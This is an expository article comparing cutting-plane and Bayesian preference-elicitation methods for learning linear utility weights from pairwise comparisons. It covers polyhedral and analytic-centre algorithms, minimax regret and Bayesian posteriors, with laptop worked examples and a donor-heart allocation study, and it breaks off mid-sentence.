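# Cutting-plane and Bayesian preference elicitation compared: queries, guarantees and assumptions

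## Learning utility weights from comparisons

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they want, so that an adviser or a computer program can choose or recommend something for them. The usual question asks which of two options the person prefers. Market researchers ask such questions about cameras, sometimes with more than two options at a time, and a team of computer scientists and surgeons recently asked volunteers about the outcomes they want from the system that allocates donor hearts. Most people find comparing options easier than putting a number on how much they value an extra year of a laptop's life. But a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and people tire of answering.

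Two families of methods are designed to learn as much as possible about a person's preferences from a few answers. Cutting-plane methods keep the set of all preferences consistent with the answers so far and remove part of that set with each new answer. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over possible preferences and update it after each answer. Both usually start from the same simple model of the person.

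### Linear utility

A utility function gives every option a number, and the person prefers the option with the higher number. If d attributes describe an option, so that x = (x1, …, xd), a linear utility function has the form

u(x) = w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd.

The weight vector w has one weight per attribute, which market researchers call a "partworth". Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give the example of a buyer who scores a car by its fuel economy, engine size and colour, each multiplied by its own weight. The attributes are known, so only the weights have to be learned. Researchers assume linearity largely because less restrictive utility functions take far more questions to learn. They also assume that a fixed weight vector exists. Viappiani and Boutilier call the utility view a methodological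 convenience, since people often construct their preferences while deciding.

A weight is hard to interpret without the scale of its attribute. The heart study in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) described each allocation system by six outcomes, including life years gained per donor heart and miles a heart travels. It rescaled every outcome to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the sign of the miles, so that a higher value was better on all six. A weight of 0.37 on life years therefore refers to the whole range of life years under consideration, and a wider range would have changed the weight.

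Comparisons also leave the overall size of the weights undetermined. Multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies every utility by 10 and leaves the order of the options unchanged. Only the direction of w matters, so researchers fix its size by convention. One convention makes the weights sum to one, so they can be read as shares of importance. The other gives the vector a Euclidean length of one, which is more convenient for geometry. With non-negative weights the two are interchangeable, but the error changes in the conversion. Zilberstein and colleagues convert an error of ε under one convention into an error of ε√d under the other, a factor of about 2.4 for six attributes. Either convention removes one unknown. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, use the sum-to-one rule to work with one coordinate fewer than there are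 attributes, since the last weight follows from the others.

With two attributes, the questioner has only one number to learn. Suppose a person buying a laptop puts weight w1 on quality and 1 − w1 on price, where a higher price score means a cheaper laptop. The true value, unknown to the questioner, is w1 = 0.3. If the weights are instead scaled to length one, the same person's weights are (0.39, 0.92).

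### A comparison as a cut through weight space

Someone with weight vector w prefers x to y when w·x exceeds w·y, that is, when w·(x − y) is positive. Their answer to a comparison of x and y therefore reveals the sign of w·(x − y) but not its size. The weight vectors for which w·(x − y) = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space of possible weights. People whose weights lie on one side of it prefer x, those on the other side prefer y, and those on the boundary are indifferent.

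Let laptop A score 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on price, and let laptop B score 0.4 on quality and 0.8 on price. The difference in utility is

u(A) − u(B) = 0.4w1 − 0.4(1 − w1) = 0.8(w1 − 0.5).

Picking A means that w1 is above 0.5, and picking B means that it is below. At the true value of 0.3, A is worth 0.52 and B is worth 0.68, so an accurate answer is B. This answer narrows the possible range of w1 from 0 to 1 down to 0 to 0.5.

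The boundary depends on the pair being compared. Suppose laptop C scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on price, and laptop D scores 0.3 and 0.7. Then u(C) − u(D) = 0.8(w1 − 0.25), so the boundary is at w1 = 0.25. The person values C at 0.62 and D at 0.58, and so picks C. Together, the two answers show that w1 is between 0.25 and 0.5. If one laptop had been better on both attributes, the boundary would have fallen outside the range of possible weights, and the answer would have been known in advance.

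With more attributes the interval becomes a many-sided solid, but the principle is the same. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester draw the two-weight case as a hexagon containing the weight vectors that earlier answers have not ruled out. A straight line divides the hexagon, and the next answer keeps the part on one side and removes the rest, which is called the cut. The hexagon is the feasible set, which Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, define as the weight vectors that perfectly fit all the answers so far.

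Real queries are harder to take in than a choice between two laptops. One query in the heart study compared a system with 9.7 life years gained per donor and a one-year waitlist survival rate of 53.5% to a system with 10.4 years and 67.4%. The second system was also slightly better for biologically disadvantaged patients and moved hearts over shorter distances. But it gave transplants to fewer waitlisted patients overall, and to 57.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 62.6% under the first. Geometrically, the query still defines one flat boundary, but in a space of six weights.

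### What the answers are for

Whether a handful of answers is enough depends on what the questioner wants to do with them.

Recovering the weights themselves is the most demanding aim. Zilberstein and colleagues pursue it because allocation policies will change with donor supply and clinical practice, and good weights can be used to score policies that nobody has yet proposed. If the estimate lies within distance ε of the true weight vector, the estimated utility of any option of length at most one is wrong by at most ε. The option with the highest estimated utility therefore has a true utility at most 2ε below that of the best available option.

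Choosing well from a fixed list can take much less information. If the shop stocks only A and B, one accurate answer shows which to recommend, and it doesn't matter whether w1 is 0.3 or 0.1. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, observes that a system can usually make an optimal decision without full knowledge of the user's preferences, and can ignore information that isn't worth obtaining. The relevant measure is the utility lost by taking the recommended option instead of the best one on the list, and errors in the weights matter only to the extent that they cause such a loss. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) also addresses how to identify the best alternative with fewer judgments.

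A questioner may instead want to predict later choices. Zilberstein and colleagues tested how well the learned weights do this by giving each participant ten more random comparisons and counting how often the weights matched the participant's answer.

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that estimated weights can predict answers well and still be inaccurate. Suppose a learner cannot choose its questions and instead receives comparisons drawn at random from some source. If the answers are exact, a moderate number of comparisons is enough to predict further answers from the same source, but for many sources no moderate number is enough to recover the weights. In the laptop example, suppose the two laptops in every comparison tie at w1 = 0.5. The estimates 0.05 and 0.45 then predict the same answer to every comparison,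 so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Ge and colleagues also show that a learner that can choose the pairs can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers.

### From weights to answers

So far we have assumed that the person answers without mistakes. A response model replaces this with an explicit assumption about how answers depend on the weights. Most work on the subject uses one of four such models.

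If answers are exact, the person always picks the option with the higher utility. Wei and colleagues assume this throughout. Zilberstein and colleagues use a version that allows a third answer for ties, which participants saw as a button marked "too close to call".

If answers are correct only within a margin δ, the user may choose the worse of two options when their utilities differ by δ or less. Choosing x over y then implies w·(x − y) ≥ −δ, whereas an exact answer would imply w·(x − y) ≥ 0. With δ = 0.1, choosing B over A rules out values of w1 above 0.625 instead of all values above 0.5.

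If answers are correct with a fixed probability, the person errs at the same rate however far apart the options are. Viappiani and Boutilier assume that a person comparing two options picks the worse one with a constant probability below one half. Boutilier's earlier paper makes a similar assumption about yes-or-no questions, with separate rates for a wrong yes and a wrong no.

Logit choice ties the error rate to the difference in utility:

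P(person picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ w·(x − y))).

γ measures how sensitive the person's answers are to differences in utility. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that a utility difference of 1/γ gives a mistake just over 26% of the time, and a difference of 5/γ less than 1% of the time. As γ grows without limit, the probability of a mistake goes to zero. For two options, this response model is the Bradley–Terry model. One can derive it by assuming that the person compares utilities with random noise added. Ge and colleagues treat it as one case of a general family, in which normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead.

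Logit choice also brings back the scale that normalisation removed. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the choice probabilities as doubling γ, so once the weights sum to one, γ measures how consistent the person is. Toubia and colleagues therefore varied the accuracy of the answers in their 2004 simulations by varying the magnitude of the partworths.

The table applies the four models to the person with w1 = 0.3. This person's utilities for A and B differ by 0.16, and those for C and D differ by 0.04.

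| Response model | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | always B | always C |
| Within a margin, δ = 0.1 | always B | either answer possible |
| Fixed probability, 80% correct | wrong 20% of the time | wrong 20% of the time |
| Logit, γ = 10 | wrong 17% of the time | wrong 40% of the time |

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) discusses medical questions in which a patient chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble, and reports that answers are most reliable far from the point of indifference and most error-prone close to it. This is some evidence for the margin or logit model over a fixed error rate. A fixed error rate probably better describes mistakes such as misreading a column or misclicking, which can happen however obvious the choice is. The margin model rules out such mistakes when the difference in utility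 is large, and the logit model makes them very rare.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Exact answers and answers within a margin translate directly into a smaller feasible set. A fixed error rate or a logit curve does not, because some chance always remains that the person answered wrongly, and so no weight vector is ever strictly excluded. What changes is how probable each one is. A Bayesian method begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weight vectors before any answer. After an answer r it computes the posterior by Bayes' rule:

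P(w | r) = P(r | w) P(w) / P(r).

The response model gives P(r | w), the probability of the answer r if w were the true weights. The denominator P(r) is the average of that probability over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one.

Suppose the questioner starts with every value of w1 from 0 to 1 equally likely and assumes that answers are right 80% of the time. When the person picks B over A, the probability that w1 is below 0.5 rises from 50% to 80%, and the average estimate of w1 falls from 0.5 to 0.35. After the person picks C over D, the probability that w1 is between 0.25 and 0.5 is 57%. If answers were assumed to be exact, that probability would be 100%, because the posterior would be the prior restricted to the feasible set and rescaled. The two approaches would then agree about which weights remain possible, but only the Bayesian approach can rank them by probability.

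Besides the answers, the calculation needs a prior and a response model. Chajewska and colleagues propose estimating the prior from the utility functions of similar people, since many medical centres already collect them. The response model that the learner assumes when it updates may differ from the one that generates the answers, because Bayes' rule does not require the two to match. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses separate symbols for them in its simulations.

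### Where the two approaches came from

Feasible-set methods come from operations research and market research. In 1976 Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius published *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, a procedure for a decision maker whose utility is linear in several objectives but who cannot write it down. The decision maker answers yes-or-no questions about trade-offs, and Zionts and Wallenius proved that the method converges. Market researchers worked on conjoint analysis, the study of how buyers trade one product feature against another. In *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser trace the field to a 1972 paper by Green and Rao, and say that Srinivasan and Shocker followed in 1973 with an estimation method based on linear programming. The 2004 polyhedral method added questions that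 adapt to each respondent's earlier answers.

The Bayesian approach grew out of decision analysis, which already had a way to value information by how much it improves a decision. Chajewska and colleagues applied that idea to questions about utility in 2000. Two years later, Boutilier treated the whole interview as a planning problem in artificial intelligence, in which the value of a question includes the later questions it makes worthwhile. Neither the Bayesian nor the cutting-plane approach was confined to one discipline. Market researchers were fitting Bayesian models to choice data before the polyhedral method appeared, and Boutilier later worked with feasible sets too. In a 2020 paper, he and Viappiani develop both frameworks in parallel without arguing for either.

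## The case for shrinking a feasible set

A questioner who keeps a feasible set doesn't have to assign probabilities to weight vectors. After setting the initial limits, the questioner rules out a weight vector only when an answer contradicts it, and can name that answer. If the laptop buyer asks why the adviser ruled out a 60% weight on quality, the adviser can point to the buyer's choice of laptop B over laptop A. This reasoning requires only that the utility function is linear and that the answers are accurate, or accurate within a stated margin.

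A posterior requires more assumptions than a feasible set. The 57% probability that w1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5 depended on an assumed accuracy of 80%. If we assume 90% instead, the same two answers give 75%, and a different prior would change the figure again. Zilberstein and colleagues complain more generally that the performance of Bayesian methods depends on the prior, the response model, the rule for choosing questions and how the posterior is approximated. They add that such methods usually produce estimates of uncertainty rather than worst-case guarantees. For a policy on donor hearts, somebody would also have to defend the prior to the people the policy affects.

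The feasible set also shows how much is still unknown. As long as the assumptions hold, the true weight vector is inside the set, so any estimate chosen from the set is at most the set's diameter away from it. The diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the set.

### Halving an interval

With two attributes, the feasible set is an interval of values for w1, and the best place to cut it is clearly the midpoint, m. The questioner asks about a pair of laptops that have equal utility when w1 = m. In one such pair, the first laptop scores 0.8(1 − m) more on quality and 0.8m less on price than the second. Its utility is then higher by 0.8(w1 − m), so the choice shows which side of m the true weight is on. The pairs A and B (m = 0.5) and C and D (m = 0.25) both fit this pattern. The table continues the interview with the person whose true weight is 0.3.

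| Question | Tie at w1 = | Gap in utility for this person | Answer shows w1 is | Feasible interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.160 | below | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.040 | above | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.060 | below | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.010 | below | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 0.015 | above | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 1/32 |

Five correct answers leave an interval of width 1/32, and ten would leave one about a thousandth wide. The midpoint after five answers is 0.297, which must be within 1/64 of the true value and is off by 0.003. No other way of choosing two-option questions can guarantee a narrower interval after five answers, because any cut away from the midpoint could leave more than half of the interval.

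The third column shows a drawback. As the interval closes in on the true weight, the two laptops become almost equally good for this person, and people make most of their mistakes when two options are that close.

With three or more attributes, the feasible set is a solid, and infinitely many planes pass through any point in its middle. A cutting-plane method therefore needs a definition of the middle, a rule for the direction of the cut, and a way to find two options whose comparison produces that cut.

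### The polyhedral method

Market researchers supplied all three. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), Toubia, Simester and colleagues proposed cutting down a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) of possible partworths by asking respondents to compare two products and say how strongly they prefer one. Each answer is an equation, so it removes a dimension from the polyhedron, and after enough answers with small errors, no set of partworths satisfies all the equations. The 2004 version asks only which product the respondent would choose. That answer is an inequality, which cuts off part of the polyhedron without removing a dimension. Because every question splits the current polyhedron, some of it remains whichever answer the respondent gives.

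Warm-up questions help define the initial polyhedron by identifying the level of each feature that the respondent likes least. That level gets a partworth of zero, so the other partworths can't be negative, and Toubia and colleagues scale them to add up to 100. Further inequalities can come from managers' judgement, an earlier survey or common sense, which implies, for example, that the partworth of high picture quality is at least that of medium. These limits are prior information too, although they don't require probabilities. A mistaken limit permanently excludes the true weights.

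**The analytic centre.** Suppose that m inequalities of the form a_i·v ≤ b_i define the polyhedron, where v is a weight vector. The gap b_i − a_i·v measures how far v is from the i-th face. The analytic centre c is the point that minimises

−log(b_1 − a_1·v) − … − log(b_m − a_m·v).

Near any face, one of the gaps approaches zero and its term grows without limit, so the minimum is well inside. Equivalently, c is the point with the largest product of distances to the faces. It also serves as an estimate of the respondent's weights after every answer. Toubia and colleagues point out that this estimate uses only the respondent's own data, whereas the usual Bayesian estimates in market research also use data from other respondents. When respondents resemble one another, c therefore misses useful information in the others' answers.

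**The longest axis.** The questioner now needs to know in which direction the polyhedron is most drawn out. The obvious definition, the longest straight line that fits inside, would require listing every corner and measuring the distances between them, which takes far too long with many attributes. The 2004 method uses an ellipsoid instead, from results that Sonnevend published in 1985. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, the ellipsoid consists of the points v for which

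(v − c)ᵀ H (v − c) ≤ m(m − 1), where H = Σ a_i a_iᵀ / (b_i − a_i·c)².

The ellipsoid is centred at c and encloses the polyhedron. A face close to c contributes a large term to H, which makes the ellipsoid short in that direction. The longest axis lies along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, which a computer can find almost instantly.

The polyhedron's longest axis meets its boundary at two points, v1 and v2. Each is a weight vector consistent with every answer so far, so we can think of them as two customers who would have given the same answers but disagree strongly about something no question has yet settled.

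**Two options.** For each imaginary customer, the method looks for the product they would like best within a budget M:

maximise v1·x subject to c·x ≤ M, and likewise for v2.

Without a budget, both customers would want every feature. Each feature uses up an amount of the budget equal to its weight at the analytic centre. If both customers use the whole budget, c·x equals M for both products, so the products tie at the centre and the cut passes through it. Since each customer prefers their own product, the cut separates v1 from v2. The program draws M at random and redraws it up to 30 times until the two products differ. If they never differ, it ends the questioning, since the polyhedron is then probably small enough for the manager's purposes.

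Before the laptop buyer answers any questions, c is (0.5, 0.5). Of the two imaginary customers, one cares only about quality and the other only about price. A point of quality uses as much of the budget as a point of price, so the first customer chooses a laptop that is strong on quality and the second chooses one that is strong on price.

A questionnaire can also offer more than two products. With four, the method uses the two longest axes, which give four imaginary customers and four products. The respondent's choice of one product over the other three adds three inequalities.

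The last step is the weakest. A camera either has a feature or lacks it, so the customers rarely spend exactly the whole budget, and the cut misses the centre slightly. Wei and colleagues also point out that the difference between the two products need not point along the longest axis, so the cut can be tilted, and two successive cuts can be nearly parallel. Their variant instead fixes a set of mutually perpendicular cuts first, then solves for a pair of options that produces each one. This bounds the number of questions in advance, which the 2004 method does not do.

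### Choice balance and post-choice symmetry

Toubia and colleagues derive these steps from four requirements. Neither option can be better on every attribute, because the answer would then give no information about the weights. Each option must be preferred under at least one weight vector that is still feasible. The other two requirements are the reason the cut goes through the centre and across the longest axis.

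Choice balance means that, given what the questioner knows, the respondent is equally likely to pick either option. Suppose that all points in the feasible set are equally likely and that a cut splits it into shares π and 1 − π. With probability π the first share remains, and with probability 1 − π the second, so the expected share remaining is

π² + (1 − π)².

A question that splits the feasible set evenly leaves 50% of it on average. One that separates a tenth of the set from the rest leaves 82% on average, because the respondent's weights are probably in the larger part.

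This argument treats the weight vectors in the feasible set as uniformly distributed. That assumption resembles a prior, although the method is described as having none. It only affects which question comes next, so if it is badly wrong, some questions will be poor, but the remaining weight vectors will still be exactly the ones that fit the answers.

Choice balance alone doesn't determine the direction of the cut. Suppose the feasible set is a rectangle 0.4 long and 0.1 wide, with a diameter of 0.41. A cut across the middle leaves a 0.2 by 0.1 piece with a diameter of 0.22, while a lengthwise cut leaves a 0.4 by 0.05 piece with a diameter of 0.40. Both cuts remove half the area, but the lengthwise cut barely improves the worst-case error because it refines the weight the questioner already knew well. Post-choice symmetry is the preference for cuts that leave a compact piece, and the method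 achieves this by cutting across the longest axis.

Toubia and colleagues distinguish choice balance from utility balance, in which the respondent finds the two options equally good. In a choice-balanced question, the options tie only at the centre of the feasible set. A respondent whose weights lie elsewhere usually has a clear favourite, so the question need not be tiring. This argument is convincing early in an interview, when the set is large. But by the fourth question in the laptop example, every weight still in the interval was close to the centre, and the options differed in utility by only 0.01 for the respondent.

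### The analytic-centre algorithm

Zilberstein and colleagues give a more recent version, built on the analytic-centre cutting-plane method that Atkinson and Vaidya introduced in 1995. It differs from the 2004 method mainly in allowing for slightly wrong answers and in constructing options from continuous scores instead of a list of product features. Using continuous scores makes it possible to place each cut exactly where intended.

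The feasible set starts as all non-negative weight vectors that sum to one. Each preference for x over y adds the constraint a·w ≥ −δ, where a = x − y and δ is the tolerance for error, and each answer of "too close to call" adds −δ ≤ a·w ≤ δ. The analytic centre minimises the barrier

Φ(w) = − Σ log w_i − Σ log(a·w + δ) − Σ [log(δ − a·w) + log(δ + a·w)].

The first sum runs over the attributes and keeps every weight positive, the second runs over the clear preferences, and the third runs over the ties. If δ is zero, a tie becomes an exact equation and has no term in the barrier. Before the first question, only the first sum has any terms, and the centre gives every attribute the same weight, which is one half for the laptop buyer and one sixth in the heart study.

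To choose a direction, the algorithm looks at how sharply the barrier curves at its minimum. Along a unit vector z, and leaving out ties, the curvature is

Σ (z_i / w_i)² + Σ (a·z / (a·w + δ))².

Each term compares how fast one moves towards a boundary with how far away that boundary is. Curvature is higher in directions where a boundary is nearer, so the answers have constrained the weights least in the direction of smallest curvature. The matrix of these curvatures is the matrix H from the ellipsoid, so this direction is essentially the ellipsoid's longest axis. The algorithm considers only directions d with d·w = 0 at the centre, so that the two options tie there. At the start of the heart study, every direction has the same curvature of 36, so the first choice of direction is arbitrary.

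The two options then come from a small step either way. Let b be the analytic centre rescaled to length one. The options are

x⁺ = (b + τd) / |b + τd| and x⁻ = (b − τd) / |b − τd|,

where the step τ = γ/√(4 − γ²) puts them a distance γ apart. The two denominators are equal, so x⁺ − x⁻ is a multiple of d, and the cut passes exactly through the centre. If a step would push a score below zero, the algorithm shortens it to 98% of the largest step possible. Zilberstein and colleagues used γ = 0.3.

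For the laptop buyer, the first centre is (0.5, 0.5), and the only available direction trades quality against price. The formula gives one laptop with scores of about 0.81 for quality and 0.59 for price, and another with the scores swapped. Both are reasonable laptops. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately avoid the sharpest possible contrast, which would be between an excellent laptop at a very high price and a free one that barely works. However, the options are hypothetical, and in the heart study there might be no allocation policy that could deliver the outcomes a participant was asked to weigh.

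The buyer picks the cheaper laptop, so w1 must be below 0.5. With δ = 0, the new analytic centre is at w1 = 0.21, below the midpoint of 0.25, because the barrier still includes a term for the limit w1 ≤ 1. The first answer has made that limit redundant, but its term still pushes the centre away from 1, so the next cut doesn't halve the interval exactly. After five correct answers, the interval runs from 0.282 to 0.329, a width of 0.047 compared with 0.031 for cuts at the midpoint. The analytic centre is worth this modest loss because a computer can find it quickly with any number of attributes.

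### The stopping test and the ex post certificate

The algorithm stops when the diameter of the feasible set is at most ε. Measuring the diameter exactly would again involve comparing corners, so Zilberstein and colleagues enclose the feasible set in a box whose sides are the ranges of the individual weights. The box's diagonal is never shorter than the set's diameter, so using the diagonal may add a question or two but can't stop the interview too early. The difference can be large at first. With six attributes and no answers, the diagonal is 2.45 and the diameter is 1.41.

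Once the test succeeds, the guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let w* be the true weight vector and ŵ the estimate.

1. Every answer is correct within the tolerance δ, so w* satisfies every constraint and is in the feasible set.
2. The algorithm takes ŵ from the same set.
3. Two points in a set are never further apart than its diameter, so |ŵ − w*| ≤ ε.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the same ε bounds the error in the estimated utility of any option of length one.

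The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose its questions, so even random questions would produce the same certificate if they shrank the set enough. The proof doesn't establish how many questions that will take, which is why Zilberstein and colleagues describe the guarantee as *ex post*. In the heart study, they ran the algorithm for at most 30 questions and then, if necessary, switched to another algorithm with a bound fixed in advance.

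In the laptop example, w1 and w2 differ by equal and opposite amounts, so the distance between two weight vectors is √2 times the difference in w1. Five midpoint cuts leave a diameter of √2/32, or 0.044, which passes the test for ε = 0.05. The analytic-centre cuts leave 0.066 and need a sixth answer. For the same accuracy in weights scaled to length one, the diameter must be smaller by the conversion factor √d, or about 0.02 with six attributes.

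The tolerance limits how small the set can become. If the answers are exact, any weight vector within δ/γ of the true one satisfies every relaxed constraint, so no sequence of questions can remove it. With the study's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.3, this distance is 0.033. Unless the true weights are near the edge of the permitted range, the diameter stays above 0.06 however long the interview lasts. A tight certificate requires a smaller δ or options that are further apart, but a smaller δ makes it more likely that a careless answer excludes the true weights.

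The estimate can also be chosen to limit the worst-case error. Wei and colleagues use the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the set, which by definition minimises the largest possible error. The analytic centre can have a larger worst-case error because it may be much closer to one end of the set than to the other.

### Recommending and asking by minimax regret

The diameter of the feasible set measures all uncertainty about the weights alike, including uncertainty that doesn't affect which laptop a buyer should choose. Minimax regret uses the same set to limit the loss from a poor recommendation.

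The regret of option x under weights w is the utility lost by taking x instead of the best option available:

R(x, w) = max over y of w·y − w·x.

The maximum regret of x is the largest value of R(x, w) over all w in the feasible set, and the minimax-regret rule recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, describe the rule as minimising the damage an adversary can do by picking the true utility function after seeing the recommendation. For each pair of options x and y, they solve a linear program to find the feasible utility function that most favours y over x. The maximum regret of x is the largest advantage that any y achieves over it.

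Suppose a shop stocks three laptops, E, F and G. E scores 0.9 on quality and 0.2 on price, F scores 0.6 on both, and G scores 0.2 on quality and 0.9 on price. The table gives the maximum regret of each laptop for several feasible intervals.

| Feasible interval for w1 | E | F | G | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | F |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | G |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.05 | G |
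| 0 to 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | G |

Before any questions, the rule recommends the compromise F because it can't be a very bad choice, whereas E or G could be. A single answer showing that w1 is below 0.5 is enough to switch the recommendation to G, with a possible loss of at most 0.05.

One option for the next question is to halve the interval by asking the buyer to compare two laptops that tie at w1 = 0.25. The buyer's answer narrows the interval to between 0.25 and 0.5, but the maximum regret of G stays at 0.05 because w1 could still be just below 0.5, the only case in which G is a mistake. The other option is to ask the buyer to compare G with F, the laptop that might turn out to be better. G and F tie at w1 = 0.43. The buyer prefers G, so the maximum regret falls to zero and the interview ends, although w1 could still be anything from 0 to 0.43.

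In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) develop strategies of both kinds for choosing among product configurations. They mainly ask whether one utility parameter is above or below some value, which keeps the feasible set box-shaped. Their "halve largest gap" strategy reduces uncertainty evenly over the whole box. They describe it as a special case of the polyhedral method, and it has the best theoretical guarantee of their strategies. "Current solution" concentrates on the parts of the utility function that matter for the decision. It has a weaker theoretical basis but needed fewer questions in their experiments, for much the same reason as in the laptop shop.

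Wang and Boutilier choose questions by how much they reduce minimax regret itself. Each question is a standard gamble, which asks whether the user would prefer outcome s for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst outcome otherwise. If the user prefers s, its utility is above l. Each of the two possible answers leads to a new level of regret, and Wang and Boutilier compare three ways of combining the two levels.

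Judging a question by its less helpful answer matches minimax regret's focus on the worst case, but it often fails because every available question has an answer that leaves regret unchanged, so by this rule none is worth asking. Taking a plain average of the two answers' improvements avoids this but can favour a question at the edge of the feasible range, where the helpful answer is impossible. The user gives the only possible answer, the set doesn't change, and the same question is chosen again. Weighting each answer by its probability solves both problems. Wang and Boutilier prove that, as long as minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement under this rule, and at least one answer to the best such question reduces regret.

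Wang and Boutilier get those probabilities by assuming a uniform distribution over the feasible set. As with choice balance, the distribution guides the questions but is not used to judge the recommendation. They say that inaccurate probabilities may lengthen the interview but do not affect the guarantee on the decision. An advocate of feasible sets can therefore use whatever is known about similar users to choose questions, without having to defend it afterwards. The system can also use the regret level to decide when to stop, either when the possible loss is acceptable or when the likely reduction in loss no longer justifies the user's effort in answering another question.

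Regret and distance between weight vectors turn out to be closely related if the list of options is rich enough. Zilberstein and colleagues consider a list that contains every non-negative profile of length one and scale the weights to length one as well. The best profile for a person with weights u is then u itself, with a utility of 1. Recommending the profile û instead loses

1 − û·u = ½ |û − u|².

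The maximum regret of û is therefore half the square of its largest distance from any feasible weight vector, so reducing that distance to 0.05 means reducing maximum regret to 0.00125. For the shop with three laptops, two answers reduced maximum regret to zero but left the weights largely unknown, so that result would be little help if the shop changed its stock.

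## The case for keeping a posterior

A certificate from a feasible set holds only if every answer was right, or right within the stated margin. Advocates of the Bayesian approach doubt that people can answer that accurately throughout an interview. If a respondent misreads one column, the true weights can be permanently excluded from the feasible set, whereas in a posterior they only become less probable. A prior also lets the questioner learn from earlier respondents, who may be similar to the next one. With probabilities, the questioner can also calculate how much a question is likely to improve the final decision, and skip it if the expected improvement is too small.

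### The laptop interview with a 10% error rate

Suppose the laptop buyer picks the better laptop 90% of the time, mistakes are independent, and every value of w1 from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The questioner asks about A and B, which tie at w1 = 0.5, and the buyer picks B. Bayes' rule changes the probability density of w1 from 1 everywhere to 1.8 below 0.5 and 0.2 above, so the probability that w1 is below 0.5 is now 90%.

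The posterior median is 0.5/1.8 = 0.278, so the questioner chooses two laptops that tie at that weight, which makes both answers equally likely. The buyer's true weight is 0.3, so the correct answer is "above". Before this answer, the probabilities were 50% below 0.278, 40% from 0.278 to 0.5, and 10% above 0.5. Multiplying them by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gives 0.05, 0.36 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives 10%, 72% and 18%.

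The probability that w1 is above 0.5 has risen from 10% to 18%, even though the two answers are compatible. A buyer with w1 = 0.7 would usually say "above" too, so this answer makes it a little more likely that the previous one was a mistake. The table shows how the interview continues when every answer is correct.

| Question | Tie at w1 = | Answer | Most probable region | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
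| 1 | 0.5 | below | 0 to 0.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.278 | above | 0.278 to 0.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.401 | below | 0.278 to 0.401 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.333 | below | 0.278 to 0.333 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.295 | above | 0.295 to 0.333 | 72% |

Five answers assumed to be exact left an interval 0.031 wide that was certain to contain the true weight. Here we allow for the buyer being wrong, so the most probable region is slightly wider, at 0.038, and there is a 28% chance that the weight is outside it.

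### The posterior for logit answers

The laptop posterior is easy to write down because it is flat between the cuts. Boutilier uses the same property: a noisy answer turns one uniform distribution into a mixture of two. Most Bayesian work needs something more flexible. A common choice is a normal prior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which can represent both the average weights of earlier respondents and the way their weights vary together. With logit answers, the posterior is

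p(w | answers) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)) × Π 1 / (1 + e^(−γ w·a_t)),

where a_t is the chosen option minus the rejected one in question t, and the product runs over all the questions. A normal prior doesn't fix the size of w, so γ can be set to 1 and the length of w takes over its role.

The right-hand side is only proportional to the posterior. To turn it into probabilities, one has to divide it by its integral over all w, and no formula for that integral is known. A normal density multiplied by a logistic curve is no longer normal, so the simple updating rules for normal distributions don't apply. In statistical terms, the prior is not conjugate to the response model.

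Other natural choices of prior and answer model also make exact updating difficult. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, combine logit answers with a uniform prior over non-negative weights that sum to one, and again find no closed form for the posterior. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, replace the logistic noise with normal noise and report that no conjugate prior is known for that case with several weights either. In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010), the person answers without error except for declaring near-ties. The exact posterior is then a mixture of truncated normal distributions, and the number of components grows exponentially with the number of questions, so this method, like the others,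 relies on approximations.

The shape of the posterior is at least convenient. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

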